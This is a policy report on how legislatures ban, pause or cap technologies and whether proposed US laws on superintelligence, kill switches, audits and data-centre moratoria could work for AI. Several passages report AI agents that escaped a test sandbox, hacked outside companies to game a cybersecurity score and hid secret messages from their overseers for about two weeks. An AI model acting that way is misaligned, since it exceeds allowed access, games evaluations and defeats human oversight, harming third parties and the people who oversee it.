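# Legislative bans and caps on developing a powerful technology, and whether they work for AI

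## How a legislature can stop or limit a technology

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures have stopped or limited technologies such as airliners, nuclear reactors and missiles by refusing to fund them, temporarily banning an activity, or capping the number or performance of what anyone may build. Some lawmakers now want to use these powers on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, roughly defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains. Most AI proposals in Congress are milder and would require safety standards, audits or incident reports. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had reached no clear consensus by early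 December on which ideas could be included in a final law.

Whether a restriction can work depends a good deal on its legal form. A refusal to fund a technology binds different people than a criminal ban does, and different people have to act to start and end each one.

### The four instruments

An appropriation refusal is a legislature's decision not to fund a programme. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner this way in 1971. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so a programme that depends on yearly federal funds shrinks or stops when Congress leaves it out of the spending bill. The technology stays legal for anyone else who can pay for it. Either chamber can bring about a refusal by itself, because an appropriation must pass both. Stiff (2020) notes in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service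 (CRS) report, that the executive branch accepts this power. When Congress withholds all money for a function that exists only by statute, the president's one remedy is a political appeal to the voters. Other statutes make a refusal hard to evade by requiring agencies to pay the money they receive into the Treasury and forbidding them to spend more than Congress has granted. The refusal ends when a later Congress votes the funds.

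A funding rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to spend money on a stated purpose. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno 2023) describes two common forms: a ban on using any of the funds for a purpose, and a ceiling that spending is "not to exceed". Under House rules, such a rider may only restrict spending. It may not change existing law, give officials new duties or tell them what to do. Whether a rider is allowed can depend on its wording. The chair ruled out of order an amendment to the fiscal year 1910 fortifications bill that required all purchased material to be of American manufacture, but a reworded version that barred spending on anything except American goods was allowable.

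These rules make a rider poorly suited to a complicated safety test. A clause that withheld money until an agency certified a system as safe would probably give the agency a new duty, so a member could object to it on the floor. But the rules take effect only if someone objects, and the House usually waives most such objections in advance. A clause that gets through has the full force of law.

Riders are also short-lived by default. Courts presume that a provision in an annual spending act lasts only for that fiscal year unless the text clearly points to the future with a word such as "hereafter" (Stiff, 2021, *Regular Appropriations Acts*). The defence spending act for fiscal year 1986 restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons using funds under "this Act or any other Act". The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, concluded that this phrase extended the restriction to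 other money available in the same year, but not to later years. Another rider told the Army Corps of Engineers to use its 1987 wetlands manual until it adopted a new one. A federal appeals court still read that rider as temporary, so it could lapse before the Corps adopted a new manual. Supporters therefore have to get a rider passed again every year, and opponents can end it by keeping it out of a single year's law, though some riders last for decades.

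The executive branch also resists riders more than refusals to fund. The Justice Department has long held that Congress may not use conditions on money to take over the president's constitutional powers, and Stiff finds that the department's objections mostly concern foreign affairs and military command. In 2011 the department objected to a rider that barred the White House science office from spending money to coordinate bilaterally with China. Such an opinion can lead an agency to spend as if the rider did not exist, though the opinion does not settle the matter in court. A rider on military AI, or on AI talks with another government, could meet the same response.

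A statutory moratorium is a law that forbids an activity until a date passes or a stated condition, called the release condition, is met. California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear reactors runs until a state commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. To enact a moratorium, the legislature must pass it and either get the executive's signature or override a veto. Anyone who then wants the activity to resume must satisfy the release condition or assemble a majority for repeal; otherwise the prohibition stays. How long it lasts therefore depends heavily on how the condition is drafted. A developer can work towards a condition that depends on its own conduct, such as passing a safety test, but can do little about one that depends on a third party, so a moratorium with the second kind of condition may last far longer than legislators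 expected. A permanent ban has no end date or release condition, so only repeal or a court can end it.

A cap is a legal limit on the number, size or performance of something that stays lawful within that limit. In 1985 Congress capped the MX, a ten-warhead nuclear missile, at 50 deployed in existing silos. Like a moratorium, a cap starts and ends by legislation, though one that Congress places in an annual act may lapse with the year. A cap also requires a unit that officials can count. Missiles in silos are easy to count, but a cap on performance needs a measurement that both sides accept.

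People do not always follow these definitions when naming laws. The Comptroller General called the anti-satellite rider a moratorium in an opinion, and people often use "ban" for all four.

### Vetoes and federal preemption

A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill, return it with objections or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*. A bill that the president ignores becomes law if Congress is still in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The veto affects the four instruments differently. If Congress refuses to appropriate money, a veto cannot supply it. A rider is part of a spending bill, which the president must accept or reject whole because the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998. A president can veto a free-standing moratorium or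 cap without rejecting a spending bill, but once the measure is law, a president who supports it can veto its repeal. Donald Trump promised before the November 2026 elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI, which has bipartisan support. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress has overridden one of his 12 vetoes, on the annual defence policy bill, according to Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy*.

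Federal law can also displace state laws, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal law explicitly displaces state law, from two implied kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves the states no room. Conflict preemption applies where nobody can obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, so a state that wants to keep reactors out has to base its law on other grounds, such as cost. Whether federal law will displace state AI laws is unsettled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.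 The main attempts at preemption since then have been executive actions, including a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a version that would let stricter state laws survive.

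### What there is to restrict in AI

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a computer has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The final numbers are the model weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run or modify the model.

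Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. For the first and usually largest stage, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text)

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about what a leading AI chip of 2023 achieved in practice, would need more than 2,800 years. Ten thousand of them would need about three and a half months. Large training runs therefore take place in big, expensive data centres, and lawmakers have found it attractive to write training compute into bills.

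A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a law applies. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers the bill covers, and those developers could go on training above it. The Sanders–Casar bill uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, to decide which work must stop. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, says development of advanced systems at or above that level would halt until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had a safety review in place. In the terms above, this is a moratorium with a release condition. While it lasted, it would work as a cap, since smaller models would stay lawful unless another part of the bill covered them. Meeting the release condition depends on the government, and companies could only lobby for it.

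People get access to a finished model in one of two ways. With most of the best-known systems, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, runs the model there and sends answers to users over the internet. The company can refuse requests, keep records, change the model or withdraw it, and a regulator knows which company to contact. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model privately and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it.

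Private companies build the most capable AI systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whose chief executives all signed a voluntary AI accord with Trump in September 2026. Refusing federal money, or attaching a rider to it, does not directly restrict what these companies do with money from investors and customers. To stop them, a law would have to impose a moratorium or cap on private parties.

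### Four tests of success

People who disagree about whether a past ban worked are often measuring different things. Four tests help to separate them.

The simplest test of a ban or cap is whether the restricted activity stopped within the legislature's jurisdiction. People can ignore a law that is in force, and a law can stop one stage of a technology, such as testing, while design work continues. Evidence is easy to find for a reactor but harder to find for an AI training run, which from outside looks much like any other use of a data centre.

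It also matters how long the work stopped, counted from the day it halted to the day it resumed. The reason it resumed matters as much as the number of years. A rider that lapsed because nobody renewed it is a different outcome from a moratorium that ended because its release condition was met.

Displacement occurs when restricted work continues in another place, under another funder or in another form. An AI company might train its next model abroad. A laboratory that lost its federal grant might find a private donor, and a developer under a compute cap might look for methods that get more out of each operation. Displacement is usually partial. Work that moves can lose staff, money and time, and a restriction that displaces half of an activity may still slow the whole.

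The hardest test is whether the technology would have stalled anyway. A moratorium on something that nobody was going to build will look like a complete success on the other three tests. The best available check is to compare places that had no such law and to look at what investors and engineers were saying before the vote. American utilities, for instance, stopped ordering reactors even in states without a moratorium. The answer is usually a judgement, and sometimes a weak one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

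How much each test matters depends on what a law is for. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that wants to halt all frontier AI development (work on the most capable models). He told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good legislation. A law with that aim could succeed by stopping development for a year or two. Sanders's permanent ban has a much harder standard to meet because it must hold indefinitely. Displacement abroad could also defeat it, since an uncontrollable superintelligence would be dangerous wherever it was built.

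## The main views on whether such laws can work for AI

Most people who have taken a public position on these laws hold one or more of five views. Some want Congress to prohibit superintelligence and then seek a treaty. Opponents expect a ban to fail or to do more harm than good. Many people inside the AI companies think a slowdown can work only if competitors slow down together and can check on each other. The sponsors of two House bills would have the government or outside auditors police particular systems without banning a whole class of them. Others support moratoria on data centres.

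People with quite different views cite the same event, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet, and hacked at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the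 economic damage was minimal, but he worries about what a more capable group of agents could do if it behaved as badly.

The break-in strengthened the case for legislation, but work on some of the proposals began before it. Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, and Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on the same day, but its authors had circulated a draft of its safety rules on June 4. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March.

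### Prohibit superintelligence at home, then by treaty

Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He argues that AI company leaders, by their own admission, only partly understand what they are building and are losing control of it, so "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

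The sponsors also want to hold the companies to their own promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Bernie Sanders's Senate office claims none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. But the sponsors want a law because OpenAI itself decided when to pause and could resume whenever it chose.

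Support for a prohibition reaches well beyond the American left. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". This would be a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, but no company could meet the conditions for lifting it by its own efforts.

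Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, makes the safety argument by comparing AI to a bridge. He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed that way about its collapse. The ranges are his own description of expert opinion, but his argument doesn't depend on the higher one, since few people would keep a bridge open with a 2 percent chance of collapse. His colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement under which governments would limit AI training and monitor the chips it needs.

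Supporters of a ban generally concede that a national law is not enough. The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate one with Chinese President Xi Jinping. The dispute is over whether a national law or an international agreement should come first. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an agreement abroad, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it only weakly addresses the worry about China.

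Casar also says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. Even so, some natural allies have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### A ban would fail or do more harm than good

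On September 22, 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). Leaders of more than 20 countries, but not the United States or China, had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Altman and Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

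Trump's main argument is that AI is a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead. He also dismissed warnings about AI by saying that the people who make them had made false predictions about global warming. This second argument is weak because many of those people are the researchers and executives who build AI, and a person's record on climate doesn't affect whether a company can control its agents.

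Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, responded to the Sanders–Casar announcement with three objections to a ban (ITIF, 2026). He argued that a ban would give up medical, scientific and economic gains that are already tangible, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He also argued that it would not stop the technology, because "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". If China gained a decisive lead, he said, the United States would be poorer and less secure, and the underlying risks would remain.

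Castro responded to an announcement almost three weeks before the sponsors unveiled their bill. His description of a "sweeping ban on future advances" fits the proposal's temporary pause better than its permanent ban on superintelligence, which would leave less capable AI legal. His point about China also depends on how long the restriction lasts. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could pause for some months and still be ahead. Under a permanent ban, it would eventually lose any lead unless China stopped too.

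Neither man claims that AI is harmless. Castro says that it "presents real questions" and wants Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work. Trump told the UN that every major technology brings challenges, and he had earlier said that the government would monitor AI through the Justice Department if necessary, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. His administration has also restricted AI when it saw a danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration had intervened twice within about five weeks to restrict or delay access to the most capable models. Lieu said that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. These were executive measures aimed at particular products,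 and the administration could withdraw them at any time, whereas it objects to rules that would bind it in advance.

### Slow down together, with verification

A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and the technology arrives at nearly the same time anyway. A company can also gain by continuing while its rivals slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company has a reason to continue whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

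In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

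The signatures are clearer evidence of concern among senior staff than of a majority view. thezvi quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn figures for workforce size, in which 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories also want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who signed said that he was not in favour of stopping. They could all sign because the letter asks only for preparation. The letter also admits that the world does not yet have the tools to pace AI development across all the leading companies, which matters for any law.

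Amodei went further in September, writing that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models, for two reasons. One is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building the next AI. He thinks this began to speed up progress drastically around the summer.

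His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

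The evaluators come first because nobody would trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. The agreement between companies needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

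Amodei used to think that a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or mount cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He now argues that current models offer so much to study that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he still rejects a ban. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

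In the sequel, however, Amodei is closer to the legislators than that phrase suggests. It sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A legal speed limit is a cap, so Amodei accepts that a legislature may limit how fast companies develop AI. He disagrees with Sanders mostly about whether it should ever tell them to stop.

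Critics object to the plan on several grounds. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the plan's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. The international step is also difficult because Amodei wants China's cooperation while keeping advanced chips out of the country. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

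### Audit or halt particular systems

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would leave companies free to build advanced AI but require them to be able to turn it off. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's House office, describes a graduated set of orders, from throttling a model's abilities to limiting access to it, suspending it or shutting it down completely. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to obey, report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model weights. Fines could reach $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and $2 million for other violations.

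Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, defends the bill by arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". His is one of several safety groups that back it. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also does, even though it would not endorse a ban. The bill's appeal is that nobody has to agree on what superintelligence is, or on whether anyone should ever build it, because officials would respond to what a particular system does.

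That is also the bill's weakness, because the power to order a halt helps only if someone notices the danger in time. If OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing, the department could hardly have ordered a halt before the attack. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale might not be covered. A shutdown order also works only if the company still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model could switch off its own servers but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

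The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act relies on inspection. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with five co-sponsors from both parties. The largest developers would face the heaviest duties, including publishing information about their models, writing plans to manage risk, submitting to independent audits and reporting safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

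The bill came from a June draft that defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do so by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Licensed auditors would have checked the largest companies every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

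Audits have wider support than any other measure in the debate. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published similar proposals in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agrees on third-party testing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, sees the same overlap between the large developers and safety advocates. Audits are surely popular partly because they stop very little. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI risk, called the bill a "positive step" because it recognises that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight. This is praise for recognising the problem rather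 than for solving it. Soares doubts that oversight or security measures would help at all once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

The bill has since moved closer to what supporters of stricter rules want. In November Politico reported that Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, was preparing a new version and might advance it without him. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. On that description, Trahan would require companies to disclose how far AI was building its own successors, while Amodei wants the law to limit how fast that can happen.

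### Restrict the buildings

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. They described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. The practical case for a moratorium is strong because a developer cannot easily hide a large data centre, which needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can see whether construction has stopped without knowing anything about the models inside.

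Many supporters of moratoria on data centre construction object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise or the loss of land near their homes, rather than to AI itself. These concerns give the moratoria broader support than a ban on superintelligence has, but that support is unstable. A company that built its own power plant and recycled its water might satisfy worried neighbours without reassuring people who fear superintelligence. A halt to construction also leaves existing data centres running.

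More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats in Congress disagree about how to respond. According to an article on the website of Ted Lieu's House office, a senior New Jersey Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee called in June for a freeze on construction, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a moderate from the same state, wanted to "keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead".

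### The questions that divide these views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for a cancer cure. But much of it depends on eight questions about how restrictions work, which past cases and recent evidence can help answer.

- Can a law define the AI it forbids? Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The 2025 statement concerned AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all of them, which is a much higher bar. Lieu and Moran avoid the problem by using money spent and earned.
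- Does refusing public money stop a technology? Congress finds this the easiest restriction to impose, and several of its best-known successes took this form. None of the five camps relies on it, because private investors pay for most advanced AI.
- Do prohibitions on private developers last? Sanders's ban would have to, whereas one OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* promised to fight any pause that went on forever.
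- Can officials count what they want to cap? Speed limits and compute thresholds both need a unit that developers cannot easily get around. Amodei's evaluators are partly an answer to this, since they would see the work from the inside.
- Can a ban reach something that people can copy? Once a model's weights are public, the government would have to find everyone who runs them.
- Can a law control AI through its chips? MIRI's researchers and Amodei both rely on hardware, the former to enforce a worldwide limit and the latter to keep China behind. Both approaches weaken if smugglers can move enough chips or if developers learn to need fewer of them.
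- Does stopping the construction of data centres slow AI, or does it move the buildings to another state or country?
- What does a national ban achieve if other countries continue? Castro thinks it achieves nothing except a Chinese lead. Sanders hopes that it would be the start of a worldwide ban, and Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. China's own position is hard to read. Xi called in July for international cooperation on AI, and in September Washington and Beijing took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but China has not offered to stop.

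## Can a law define the AI it forbids?

A law can define the AI it forbids by what the system can do or by how much computation is used to train it. The Sanders–Casar bill, formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would do both, permanently banning systems with certain abilities and pausing work on systems above a level of training compute. A definition based on abilities is close to what people fear, but nobody can test whether a system meets it before the system exists. Officials can check a compute threshold before training starts, but compute is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less compute.

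### The permanent ban

Under the bill, a system would count as artificial superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system.

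The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. The summary that Bernie Sanders's Senate office issued with the September 3 announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The sponsors' September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires that the system "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the office on September 3 as targeting systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the office may not have settled on a standard at first.

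The word "match" would have extended the ban to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call explains as AI that equals human reasoning. Several of the largest companies openly aim to build it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If the law had been in force with the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence against OpenAI. With "exceeds", the prosecutor would also have to show that Astra was better than people at most things.

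Neither version specifies which people the system has to beat. Suppose officials listed 100 mental tasks, and a model did better than a typical adult on 80 of them but better than a leading specialist on only 30. It would exceed human performance in most tasks if compared with the typical adult, but fall well short if compared with the specialist. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a list of mainly written exams would favour current models more than one that included running a business for a year. Somebody would have to settle the list, the comparison group and the test conditions before a company could know whether it was breaking the law.

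An earlier Senate bill has a similar gap, but it does less harm there. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses "match or exceed" but also requires that the AI be able to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, and that it have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. AI that only equalled people at most tasks would fall outside the definition. More importantly, S. 2938 does not ban superintelligence. It uses the term to tell a government testing programme what to look for, so a mistake about where the line falls would lead to a bad report, but nobody would go to prison for it.

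### The list of dangerous abilities

A ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late, since the sponsors worry that people could not control such a system once it existed. The bill therefore also covers any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. A company that used such a system only internally would still be deploying it under the bill.

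The list starts with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it includes breaking into computers. According to Roll Call, it also includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This clause would affect what is illegal in the next few years much more than the permanent ban would. Changing "match" to "exceeds" narrowed the definition of superintelligence, but a system well below human level at most tasks could still be illegal because of a single listed capacity.

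Reason argues that the clause would outlaw AI that companies already have. The sponsors say in their release that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. This objection is hard to answer on the wording that Reason quotes. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports Casar's promise that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". That promise is consistent with the temporary pause, which spares systems already on the market, but it is consistent with the precursor ban only if the systems behind ChatGPT display none of the six traits or the bill exempts them.

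Whether a ban covers a system depends largely on how much of a trait the law requires. A chatbot that bluffs in a game of poker has deceived a human, and a tool that fixes a researcher's code has accelerated AI research a little. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great" acceleration. Contrary to what Reason says, the word "automate" requires a similar judgement, because a system can automate one step of a project while people still choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the results. A workable definition would have to specify how much of the research a system could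 do without human direction.

Broad wording is fairly common in safety law. Congress requires new drugs to be safe and effective, and lets the Food and Drug Administration decide what evidence proves it. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could similarly turn the six traits into tests with pass marks. But Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI. If the clause took effect at once, companies would have to obey it before the department had written any tests.

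That would be a serious problem in a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. The bill's penalties also cover both intentional and reckless violations, and a person is generally reckless when they know of a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. Without a duty to test, the law could punish the more careful company, because an executive who had seen a model nearly pass a hacking test would know of the risk, while one whose company ran few tests could more easily claim ignorance.

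### The pause, the department and the penalties

The temporary pause uses a numerical threshold of 10^25 operations, so it avoids most of these arguments. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, and companies often use it to correct bad behaviour. Read literally, the pause would stop a company from fine-tuning a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

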